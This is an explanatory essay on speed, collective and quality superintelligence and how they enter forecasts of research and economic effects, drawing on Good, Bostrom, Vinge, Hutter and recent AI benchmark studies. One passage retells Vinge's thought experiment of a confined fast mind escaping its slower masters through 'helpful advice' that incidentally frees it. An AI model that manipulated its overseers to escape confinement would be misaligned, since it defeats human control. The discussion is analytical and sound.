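# Speed and power superintelligence and their use in forecasts

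## What superintelligence is and how a machine could surpass people

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). An enhanced human brain could also meet it, but writers now use the word almost only for machines. A machine could surpass people by thinking much as they do but far faster, by combining a great many minds that work together, or by solving problems that people cannot solve however long they work. Forecasts of how such machines would affect research, technology and the economy often assume one or more of these advantages.

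### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

In the best-known early statement of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

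Good did not say in that passage how the machine would come to surpass people. Elsewhere he wrote that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation but that people had more imagination, so a machine that was only a faster calculator would not have met his definition.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most capable people in nearly every field, from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. The definition does not depend on what the intellect is made of, so a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue could all qualify, whether or not they were conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he denied that they are intellects and pointed out that a single brain outperforms them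 at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

By 2014 Bostrom had extended the idea to groups, and his book treats collective superintelligence as a separate form. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, defines such a group as one that vastly outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general domains, which excludes ordinary firms.

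### Human-level AI, narrow AI and the bar above them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard than superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the term AGI for a system that performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must perform above that level and across many domains, so a pocket calculator doesn't qualify. The report also excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in only one domain.

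Their standard is well above Good's cleverest man. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Twenty thousand experts would do 200,000 years of work in that time. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such groups in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The date matters because people with unlimited time and tools could in principle meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem.

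A system that performed at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would fall between AGI and this bar. Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, but they see no need for an exact border because they treat intelligence as a continuum. In principle, they measure it by the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. They use the score to give "more generally intelligent" a formal meaning and do not apply it literally to real systems. Such an average is less useful for forecasting, because two systems with quite different strengths could have similar scores, and a forecaster needs to know those strengths.

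As of October 2026, AI is already superhuman at some tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI, and they warn that progress may stay jagged, with AI far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others. Mathematics is among its strongest areas. That month, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026).

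### Speed, number and cognitive power

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's book, uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The example applies fairly well to minds.

Speed is the baker who mixes and ices in a tenth of the usual time. Any competent baker could have made the same cake. A speed superintelligence, likewise, can do what a human mind can do, but much faster, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. (The oven takes as long as ever, which will matter later.)

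Bostrom bases his case for a large speed advantage on hardware. Electronic components can work about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. These ratios do not show how much faster a machine would think, because billions of neurons work at once in a brain. In 1998 Bostrom put the brain's capacity at up to 10^17 operations a second, and cited a lower estimate of 10^14. Even at the lower estimate, a single processor that performs two billion operations a second, one after another, would need nearly fourteen hours to match one second of the brain's work. Engineers can run many processors in parallel, but the speed of the whole system then depends on how well the work can be divided among them.

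Adding more minds is like hiring more bakers. Ten bakers can make ten times as many cakes as one, but they can't finish a single cake in a tenth of the time. *Superintelligence 5* gives the similar example of searching for a single fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups also spend effort on communication, but software can avoid some of that effort. As Genewein and colleagues point out, engineers can copy a program together with everything it has learned, and similar copies can share what they learn directly, whereas human colleagues have to talk and write.

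A machine with power superintelligence can solve problems that people cannot solve in practice, even with much more time. The term is not established, and it means here what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. His analogy is the gap between people and other animals: a chimpanzee would not learn algebra even if it had a few extra centuries. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, adds that such a system is at least as fast as a typical human mind, which excludes a machine that needs a thousand years for each answer. Real cases can be hard to classify, because a large enough advantage in speed can look like a difference in power.

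The evidence for the three advantages is not equally direct. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing:

- faster input and output
- faster internal processing
- larger memory
- freedom to move between computers
- exact copying
- direct sharing of experience

Most of these advantages would make machines faster or more numerous. Larger memory comes closest to adding cognitive power, since a mind that holds more of a problem at once may be able to solve harder problems. It is unclear from them whether more computing lets a machine solve harder problems in general. New capabilities might grow in proportion to computing, or each further gain might take exponentially more of it. A forecaster who trusts the hardware trends therefore has more reason to assume fast and numerous machines than powerful ones.

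### Two meanings of "power"

A powerful machine may be one that can solve hard problems, or one that can change the world because it has money, machinery, legal authority or people willing to do as it asks. Humans often have one kind of power without the other. A mathematician may prove what nobody else could and still have no say over anything outside her office, while a minister of average ability controls billions in spending.

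From here on, "cognitive power", or "power" for short, means how hard a problem a system can solve when it has ample time. "Influence" means the ability to change the world through resources, authority and cooperation. Bostrom also uses the term "optimization power", which is roughly the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, the same reading group's guide to his next chapter, gives a formula in which growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Optimization power is an input to progress, so it is different from the cognitive power of the finished system.

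The claim that cognitive power brings influence needs its own argument. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Physics and computational complexity limit what any intellect can work out, and they think it far from certain that a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. Even when an answer is correct, a person or machine must have the means to act on it.

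### The premise and the steps of a forecast

Good's argument about the intelligence explosion already has the form of a conditional forecast. He supposed that a certain kind of machine existed and worked out what would follow. This supposition is the premise, which is what a forecaster assumes about the machines before deriving any effects. The effects then follow in a chain of steps. In forecasts about superintelligence, the chain is commonly that the machines do research, the research yields new technology, and the technology raises economic output.

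Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to that year's Edge question, observed that every invention and scientific theory so far has come from a human intellect. Human brain power is therefore "arguably" the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, machines that lift this limit would speed up everything that depends on brain power. But if experiments, capital or permission hold progress back as much as thinking does, better minds alone would speed it up less.

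Splitting a forecast this way lets a reader accept the steps while doubting the premise, or the reverse. Suppose someone gives the premise a probability of 50 percent and each of three later steps 80 percent, provided that everything before it has held. The conditional forecast then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The unconditional probability that the premise and all three steps hold is half of that, about 26 percent. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore quote different figures, if one gives the conditional probability and the other the unconditional one.

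Genewein and colleagues suppose that hardware and algorithms keep improving as they have, cutting the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold every year. Work that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They conclude that almost anyone could then buy standardised cognitive work cheaply, and they call this "Cognitive Industrialization". The premise is fairly modest because it includes no increase in cognitive power. Machines would solve the same problems they solve now, more often and for less money, so the scenario would hold even if the most advanced systems stopped becoming more capable.

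It could still fail at later steps. More advanced systems might need so much computing that they use up the savings, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where each side has to match the other. Tasks that still require people would become bottlenecks, limiting the whole process because machines cannot speed them up. Genewein and colleagues say that conclusions about jobs and the economy need assumptions beyond the falling price of computing.

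The three advantages enter the chain at different places:

- Speed feeds the research step. It shortens the thinking between one experiment and the next, and so helps most in fields where thinking takes up most of the time.
- The number of minds feeds research wherever a field has many questions that can run side by side. It also feeds the economic step directly, because copies can do paid work without inventing anything.
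- Cognitive power feeds the step from research to technology, since it bears on whether the machines find things that people would never have found.

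## Telling a speed advantage from a power advantage

A forecast that starts from fast machines will soon differ from one that starts from powerful machines, so a forecaster needs a way to tell the two kinds of machine apart. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, distinguished between them two decades before Bostrom's book.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought confinement was hopeless. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Each year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. After some years of thinking, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful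 advice" that would incidentally set him free.

The prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment is no cleverer than his masters and escapes only because he has much more time to think. Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at a million times human speed, three weeks would contain more than 57,000 years of thought.

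"Strong superhumanity" would require a mind built differently from ours, not just one that runs faster. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what it would be like, and used a sped-up dog's mind as an analogy: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, but he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

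The dog example shows that more time cannot make up for every lack of ability. It is weaker evidence about minds more capable than ours, because people have language, writing and mathematics, which dogs lack, and perhaps a mind with those tools can solve almost any problem given enough time.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which are speed, collective and quality. The speed form closely matches weak superhumanity, and the quality form matches strong superhumanity. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", while a quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

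Bostrom's simplest example of the speed form is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. Such an emulation is a computer model of a brain, detailed enough to think as the brain does. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (a millionth of a thousand years is just under nine hours).

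Bostrom also describes a friend dropping a teacup in front of a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed. He says the cup would seem to take several hours to fall, though a one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter. The mind would have plenty of time to think about the cup, but it couldn't catch it without a body that moves as fast as it thinks. According to *Superintelligence 5*, which summarises the chapter, such a mind might cope with the slowness of the world partly by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world.

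A natural measure of a speed advantage is the speed-up factor, the time a human takes to do a piece of thinking divided by the time a machine takes to do the same piece. Power has no such measure, and *Superintelligence 5* points out that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by ten, especially since there are different ways to improve it. This may be one reason Vinge found that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, even though he expected thinking about the strong model to produce better guesses.

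The two advantages can also occur separately. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* considers limiting an AI's hardware to make it safer, but warns that a machine slowed to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. Vinge mentions a machine that would equal a human mind in everything but speed, because its weak hardware would make it "literally slow".

### A test in two questions

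The test applies to one task at a time, with a fixed standard for the result. If a competent person could meet that standard with unlimited time, the machine's advantage on that task is speed. If one person could not but a large, well-organised group could, the machine has the advantage of many minds working together. If neither could, the advantage is power.

The "unlimited" time in the test needs a limit. With endless time and enough paper, a person could carry out any computer program by hand, so nothing would count as a power advantage. The limit must also be short enough that people can't build a superintelligence first, a loophole that Genewein and colleagues closed. A workable version of the test gives one person a working life of forty years, and ten thousand people ten years. It also specifies which tools they may use and does not let them copy the machine's program.

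Whether a machine's advantage is one of speed or power also depends on which person it is compared with. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* uses a typical human mind as the standard. Suppose a machine does in a day something that only the best living mathematician could do, and that would take her a year. The machine has a speed advantage over her and a power advantage over nearly everyone else. When the comparison is with a group, Genewein and colleagues use the best result the group could achieve, whether that comes from its most capable member or from a team of the ideal size.

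Suppose a program translates a novel in a minute, and a good translator would need six months to do it as well. The program's advantage is speed. If it can do this in two hundred languages, its range is an advantage of number, because nobody could learn them all to that standard in forty years, but a large agency could employ people who know them. In large software jobs, the advantage is often speed. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that rewrote a program of 500,000 lines in another programming language in under two weeks, which programmers can also do, but more slowly.

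A chess engine that examines 100 million positions a second gets through 18 billion in a three-minute move. A person who checked one position a second, without sleep, would need about 570 years to check that many. Ten thousand people could do it in three weeks, and could finish a game of forty such moves in a little over two years. On these figures, the engine's advantage over the group is only one of speed. In practice the work would not divide so neatly, because an engine uses what it finds in one line of play to skip others, and the people would have to keep telling each other what they had found. Tools matter even more, because a group with 2010 technology could run a chess program, and a computer had already beaten the world champion in 1997.

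An AI's proof doesn't by itself show a power advantage, even if it is correct and no person had found one. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It concerns "blow-up", in which a solution becomes infinite after a finite time. Perhaps few people had tried to find such a proof, or somebody was a year away from it. Thousands of person-years of failed work by able mathematicians would be much better evidence of power, though even then the earlier mathematicians may have lacked a tool that the machine had. How the machine found the proof also matters. If it tried a million routine approaches and one of them worked, a large group of people could perhaps have done the same.

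A single example of people doing a task can firmly establish that a machine's advantage at it is one of speed. The conclusion that the advantage is one of power stays open to revision, because no number of human failures quite proves that people can't do the task. If mathematicians find a machine's proof easy to follow, that is only weak evidence that they could have found it themselves, because following a proof is easier than finding it.

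Genewein and colleagues also consider a different test for superintelligence, in which the machine works once alone and once with a large group of people. The machine passes if the two results are virtually the same. They prefer their other definition, partly because this one may be much harder to meet. This test also would not separate speed from power, because people who think 10,000 times more slowly than the machine would contribute almost nothing before the work was finished, even if they were just as clever.

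### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists face a similar problem when they decide how long a test should last. As *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* explains, a power test gives people enough time to finish every item, and the score depends on how many answers are right. An example would be six hard geometry problems with a whole day to solve them. A speed test has fairly easy items but too many for most people to finish, such as three hundred simple sums in five minutes, and the score is the number they complete.

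Many real tests mix speed and power. Most people don't finish, but the examiner scores them on the number of correct answers. A low score may then mean that someone was slow or that the problems were too hard for them, and there is no way to tell which from the total.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined ability without regard to time, as the level of difficulty at which a person has an even chance of succeeding at a kind of task "in infinite time". *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, which quotes him, adds that people don't need infinite time in practice, because the gains from working more slowly eventually level off.

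Measuring this levelling-off helps answer the first question of the test. Suppose able people solve 20 of 100 problems in an hour, 35 in a day, 38 in a week and the same 38 in a month. A machine solves 60 in a minute, including all of those 38. Its advantage on the 38 is speed. Its advantage on the other 22 looks like power, because people solved nothing new after the first week. If they had still been solving new problems in the last week of the month, speed could have explained the 22 as well. Even without such progress, the limit may not be permanent. The people may have been tired, or they might have solved more after spending a year learning a new branch of mathematics.

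Among people, speed and ability tend to go together. According to *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, scores on timed and untimed versions of intelligence tests correlate well, so an examiner can still learn a good deal about reasoning from a timed test. But a time limit also tends to introduce a separate speed factor, so a timed reasoning score seems to combine reasoning with mental speed. Inferring reasoning ability from timed performance is much riskier with machines, since a pocket calculator is far faster than any person at sums but can do hardly anything else.

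Psychologists designed these tests to compare people with each other, and using them to define "power" in a machine is an analogy. Some AI researchers do apply the speed tests directly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases a tenth of its total score on ten kinds of simple speed, such as reading and arithmetic, and awards one percent for each in which the AI at least matches a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) leaves speed out of its list of cognitive faculties but still recommends measuring it across all of them. It treats speed as only partly cognitive, since both a good strategy and a better network connection can shorten the work.

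### Hutter's difficulty

All these comparisons assume that a faster mind gives the same answers sooner. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter questions that assumption in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence itself rises rapidly far beyond the human level. Whether a speed explosion looks like an intelligence explosion depends on what speeds up.

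If an agent and the environment it interacts with both run twice as fast, they do exactly what they would have done before, in half the time. The change is detectable only against an outside clock, so the inhabitants of a simulated world could not notice if their whole world sped up with them, unless they could see ours. They would then see people in our world slow down, and Hutter remarks that these people would seem slower "but not dumber".

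If only the environment speeds up, the effect on the agent is the same as if it had slowed down, but its decisions may improve because it receives more information between actions. Hutter gives the example of colleagues who respond very slowly, where you would get more done if they answered faster. There must be a limit, since an agent with fixed computing resources can only process so much information.

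If an agent speeds up but its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each thing it observes, so it makes better decisions and looks more intelligent from outside. A chess player who can think for ten hours about each move will beat an equal who has ten minutes. If her mind runs sixty times faster, those ten hours take only ten minutes on the clock, and her opponent, who sees only good moves, can't tell whether her mind is faster or better. The benefit of extra thinking time may also have a limit. A detective with three clues gains something by thinking about them for a second week, but after a century more thought would probably add very little.

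Hutter also asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same output is more intelligent. If not, speed and intelligence are different things. But many AI programs use "anytime" algorithms, which give better answers the more computing they get, so faster hardware changes their answers as well as the time they take. He concludes that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial".

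Exhaustive search is the extreme case, because a machine that tries everything needs no insight. In noughts and crosses there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. A person who spent ten seconds on each, eight hours a day, would get through them in about four months and could then play as well as any machine, because they would play perfectly. Chess has a perfect strategy too, and a sufficiently fast computer could find it by searching every line to the end. Hutter calls the search infeasible, though he suggests that the universe might just contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, and probably not for a perfect Go player. With that much computing, speed alone would be enough to play chess perfectly.

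Speed is a very inefficient way to get power, however. If each further step multiplies the possibilities by *b*, a speed-up factor of *s* lets the search go only log *s* / log *b* steps deeper in the same time. For a combination lock, *b* is 10. A machine that tries a billion codes a second can cover every 16-digit code in a year, and a machine a million times faster can cover every 22-digit code in the same time. In chess, with about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a million times the speed lets a plain search look about four moves further ahead, counting the moves of both sides. Clever pruning gets more out of the same speed, but that gain comes from using a better method.

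Hutter distinguishes intelligence from speed. He says people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. He leaves open how far intelligence can exceed the human level. If it has an upper limit and people are already near it, superior machines could differ from us only in speed and available information. He doubts this but says he can't rule it out. Anyone who assumes power superintelligence has to assume that intelligence can go well beyond the human level.

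### Deadlines and uneven savings

A finite deadline restores much of the distinction between speed and power, because it limits what a machine can achieve by speed alone. Search solves both locks and chess if it has endless time. In a year, the faster machine can open any lock of up to 22 digits but isn't guaranteed to open one with 30. A machine that finds a flaw in the lock's design may open either lock in a minute.

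The drawback is that the test's result then depends on the deadline. A machine that thinks exactly as a person does, but 10,000 times faster, could spend a year on one long argument in which each step depends on the one before. A person would need 10,000 years, and a group couldn't finish sooner by dividing up the steps. Neither could do it under the limits set above, so the test would classify the machine's advantage as power, even though it comes only from speed.

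Mistaking a speed advantage for a power advantage does little harm in a forecast of what gets discovered this century, because people would not have reached the result either way. It matters if the forecaster also reasons about the machine itself. A machine that is only fast would be an ordinary thinker on hardware 10,000 times slower, while one with real cognitive power would still be extraordinary. Forecasters can check for the mistake by giving people progressively more time on shorter problems of the same kind. If people keep improving until the time runs out, speed is the more likely explanation for the machine's advantage.

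Improvements in speed and in quality also tend to save time in different patterns. When a processor becomes twice as fast, every calculation takes half as long. A better method may save almost no time on one task and nearly all of it on another, and it can suddenly make an infeasible problem solvable in an afternoon. Suppose the old way of sorting a list takes *n*² steps for *n* items and a new way takes about *n* log₂ *n*. The new way cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 15 for a hundred items and about 50,000 for a million, but it doesn't help with tasks that involve no sorting.

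Vinge gives a larger-scale example. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection. People can work through "what if" questions in their heads, which he says lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. This looks like a speed advantage, but it comes from an ability that other animals mostly lack.

Uneven savings therefore suggest improved quality but don't prove it. Extra memory can also help with some tasks and not others, and a faster mind saves little time on a task that consists mostly of waiting. Speed can even improve quality directly. An instrument that takes a hundred independent measurements in the time it used to take one can average them, which cuts the random error to a tenth.

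### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom gave a reason to care less about the distinction in the long run. A system's direct reach covers the tasks it can do itself, and its indirect reach also includes those it could do by first building something better suited to the job. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others.

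A collective superintelligence does best when a task can be split into parts. A speed superintelligence can also handle long chains of thought in which each step depends on the last. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, by doing the parts one after another and avoiding most of the communication overhead. A possible exception is that groups combine people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. A quality superintelligence can do tasks that neither of the others could do directly.

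Either form of superintelligence could lead to the other. A powerful machine could design faster chips and run many copies of itself. A fast machine might gain power through research on better minds, or through study. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes hypothetical AIs that, by running fast and in parallel, could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that is only five years old, which no person could do. Such an AI might immediately see what a human expert would never notice. It would then have gained something very like power through long practice, which its speed and parallel running made possible.

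Bostrom's claim that a fast mind could gain power indirectly, by designing a better mind, holds only if the starting mind can recognise an improvement and carry it out. A fast dog could spend a million years with the same textbook and learn no mathematics, so it could not design a human mind, let alone a better one. Human-level machines seem to meet the condition better than dogs do, since people already build machines that outdo them at particular tasks. But designing a much more powerful mind may itself take more than human power.

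The fast minds may also need more hardware. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated society with fixed computing resources, even if its members improve their algorithms. More recent trends are partial evidence against this. Genewein and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train a system to a given level about threefold a year. After ten years at that rate, a fixed stock of computers could train nearly 60,000 times as many systems to that level. But this figure alone doesn't show how far the same computers could raise the level.

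*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) takes the argument from convertibility much further. It argues that because an AGI could achieve all three forms of superintelligence, there is no difference between AGI and superintelligence, and a rapid takeoff follows from the definitions. The argument fails because a definition can't establish how long an AGI would take to become superintelligent. A medical student can become a surgeon, for example, but only after years of training.

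How much the distinction matters to a forecast depends on how long fast machines would take to design a powerful one. Suppose the design would take people 500 years of thought. Machines that think 1,000 times faster than people would do that thinking in six months, so someone forecasting twenty years ahead could perhaps treat fast and powerful machines alike. Machines that think only 10 times faster would need fifty years for the thinking alone, so the same forecaster should expect fast machines but no powerful ones from this route. In both cases, any chipmaking or experiments required would add more time.

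## Measuring speed and power in existing systems

Forecasters who want to estimate either advantage have to start from existing systems. To calculate a speed-up factor, researchers compare the time a machine takes with the time a person takes. To measure power, they need problems hard enough that the machine fails some of them even with ample time. Most published AI tests measure neither speed-up nor power directly, so their results require some interpretation.

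### Time to a correct result

AI companies often quote speed in tokens per second. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a language model writes its reasoning and its answer one token at a time. A model that writes 200 tokens a second will finish later than one that writes 100 if it needs three times as many tokens. A speed-up factor should be based on the clock time from setting the task to having a correct result, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking.

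Suppose a program takes 10 minutes per attempt, half of its attempts succeed, and a person needs 20 minutes to check each one. A correct result takes two attempts on average, or 2 × (10 + 20) = 60 minutes. If a person would need two hours to do the task, the speed-up factor is 2. Counting only the program's running time for one attempt would give a factor of 12. Making the program ten times faster would raise the factor only to about 2.9, while making every attempt succeed, with the same checking, would raise it to 4.

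Failures can also take longer than successes. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) studied thousands of attempts by AI models at mathematical puzzles. The median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Timing only the successes therefore makes the models look much faster than they are.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Agents are models that use tools and work through many steps. The human times in this comparison also need careful interpretation. METR bases most of them on successful attempts only, which makes people look faster, but it thinks the times are probably still too long, because its contractors know less about each task than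 someone who does such work every day. METR doesn't publish exact times for the agents because they vary greatly with the company running the model and the agent's setup. The reported speed advantage is far smaller than that of Bostrom's emulation, which runs at 10,000 times human speed.

### Answers that come too late

How much a machine's speed matters depends on how much time is available. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulated an automated laboratory in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept a sample, reject it or keep working on it. Accepting a good sample was worth 1, accepting a bad one cost 1, and rejecting was worth very close to 0. The researchers could calculate the best decision, so they could measure the model's "regret", the expected value it lost by choosing something else.

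When time was ignored, reasoning before answering cut the model's average regret from 0.268 to 0.057 over 1,200 decisions. About 70 percent of the improvement came from avoiding one mistake, asking for more work when accepting was best. The model wasn't told that the decision was final and had to infer that no time was left.

They then set deadlines on new decisions, offered only "accept" and "reject", and treated a late answer as a rejection. With 60 seconds allowed, reasoning was worth 0.123 more per decision than answering directly. With 2.1 seconds, the advantage fell to 0.005, and only 54.5 percent of the reasoned answers arrived in time. These deadlines were measured from when the software sent the request. When they were measured from when the laboratory measurement became available, the advantage at 2.1 seconds was zero, because preparing and spacing out the requests had usually used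 up the time before the model began.

The late answers also tended to be more valuable. Barazandeh and colleagues recorded one set of answers and checked which would have met a 2.1-second deadline. About 45 percent of the reasoned answers would have, and these gained an average of 0.05 over rejecting the sample, while the late ones would have gained 0.25. Multiplying the share on time by the average value of all the answers predicts a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023. Some kinds of decision were both slower and more valuable, which explains part of the gap. When the researchers compared similar decisions, the prediction was still about twice the actual gain.

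A forecaster can therefore get the wrong result by combining average speed with average quality, even when both figures are correct. A forecaster who expects machines to control fast processes needs speed and quality measured on the same answers. The size of the effect will vary with the model. The researchers detected neither a gain from reasoning nor an effect of the deadline for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already decided well without reasoning first.

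### The hardest problems solved with ample time

To measure power, researchers have to remove the time limit, as psychologists do in a power test, and let the machine think for longer until its results stop improving. Haiku 5.5 seems to have reached that point early, since its results were not detectably better at the medium and high reasoning settings than at the low one.

*MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example, from visual puzzles. It tested models on a version of Rush Hour, a game in which the player shifts vehicles around a crowded car park until a red one can leave. The hardest level needed at least five moves. Five PhD students also played, and the researchers simulated time limits by counting only the correct answers each student gave within a certain number of seconds. Google's Gemini 3 did better than people limited to 5 seconds and worse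 than people limited to 10.

This result compares accuracy and does not account for how long Gemini 3 took. People with more time did much better, solving over 60 percent of the hardest puzzles. More thinking did not help the models in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens on average on its high setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. The models were limited by power, not speed, on these puzzles, so faster hardware would have produced the same wrong answers sooner.

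The shortfall depended on how the researchers presented the puzzle. When Zeller and colleagues described the car park in text, with coordinates and sizes for every vehicle, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people. The human sample was only five students, two of whom were co-authors who knew the task. Newer models have since replaced both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1.

Puzzles that people can solve can show where a machine falls short of them, but not how far it surpasses them. The research institute Epoch AI tried to measure higher levels of ability with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best AI score was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch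 declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

This is strong evidence of mathematical ability, and the rise took only fourteen months. But whoever sets such a problem has to know the answer to mark it, so at least one person could already solve each one. Under the two-question test, a perfect score therefore shows at most an advantage of number. Probably no single mathematician could solve all 43 problems in a working life, while a group that included the people who set them could.

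Problems that nobody has solved would be better evidence. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and many are still open. Nobody knows how long people would need to solve an open problem, but the work they have already put in without success gives a lower limit. Specialists have spent decades on some of Erdős's problems and perhaps an afternoon on others. A count of Erdős problems solved by AI is therefore weak evidence of power without an estimate of how hard people had tried to solve each one. Someone also has to search the literature for existing proofs, because a model trained on a great deal of published mathematics may reproduce one that mathematicians have forgotten.

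### How effort grows with difficulty

If a machine were simply a faster person, it would be faster by the same factor on easy problems and hard ones. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested a different pattern, in which machines take each small step much faster than people but are worse at ruling out useless directions, so that they fall behind as problems get harder. Holmes and Schmitt tested his suggestion by fitting the equation

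t_machine = a × t_human^b

where the two times are those that the machine and a person need for the same problem. If *b* is 1, the speed-up factor is 1/*a* on every problem, which is what a pure speed advantage would look like, and a small *a* makes the advantage large. If *b* is above 1, the machine loses ground on harder problems, as Gowers suggested. If *b* is below 1, it gains ground.

Suppose a machine needs 36 seconds for a problem that takes a person an hour. With *b* = 1, it needs an hour for a problem that takes a person 100 hours, so it is 100 times as fast as a person on both. With *b* = 0.8, the harder problem takes it only about 40 times as long as the easier one (100^0.8 is 39.8), or about 24 minutes. Its speed-up factor therefore rises from 100 on the easier problem to about 250 on the harder one.

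The problems came from Project Euler, a website that publishes mathematical puzzles with a single numerical answer. Solving one usually takes both a mathematical idea and a computer program. The site records how long after publication each member first submits the right answer, and Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time. For the models, they used 3,840 attempts at 50 problems by 26 configurations. A configuration is a model run at a particular setting, sometimes with extra software that lets it retry or break up the problem.

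The researchers measured the models' effort in tokens, not clock time. For each problem, they divided all the tokens a model used, including those in failed attempts, by the number of successful attempts. They left out problems that the model solved in fewer than half of its attempts, because one lucky success could distort the result.

Of the 25 configurations with usable fits, 20 had *b* below 1. The value was 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.64 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.4 therefore used about 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that took people ten times as long. The five configurations above 1 all used the extra software, and most of those estimates were very uncertain. The results on these puzzles went against Gowers's suggestion.

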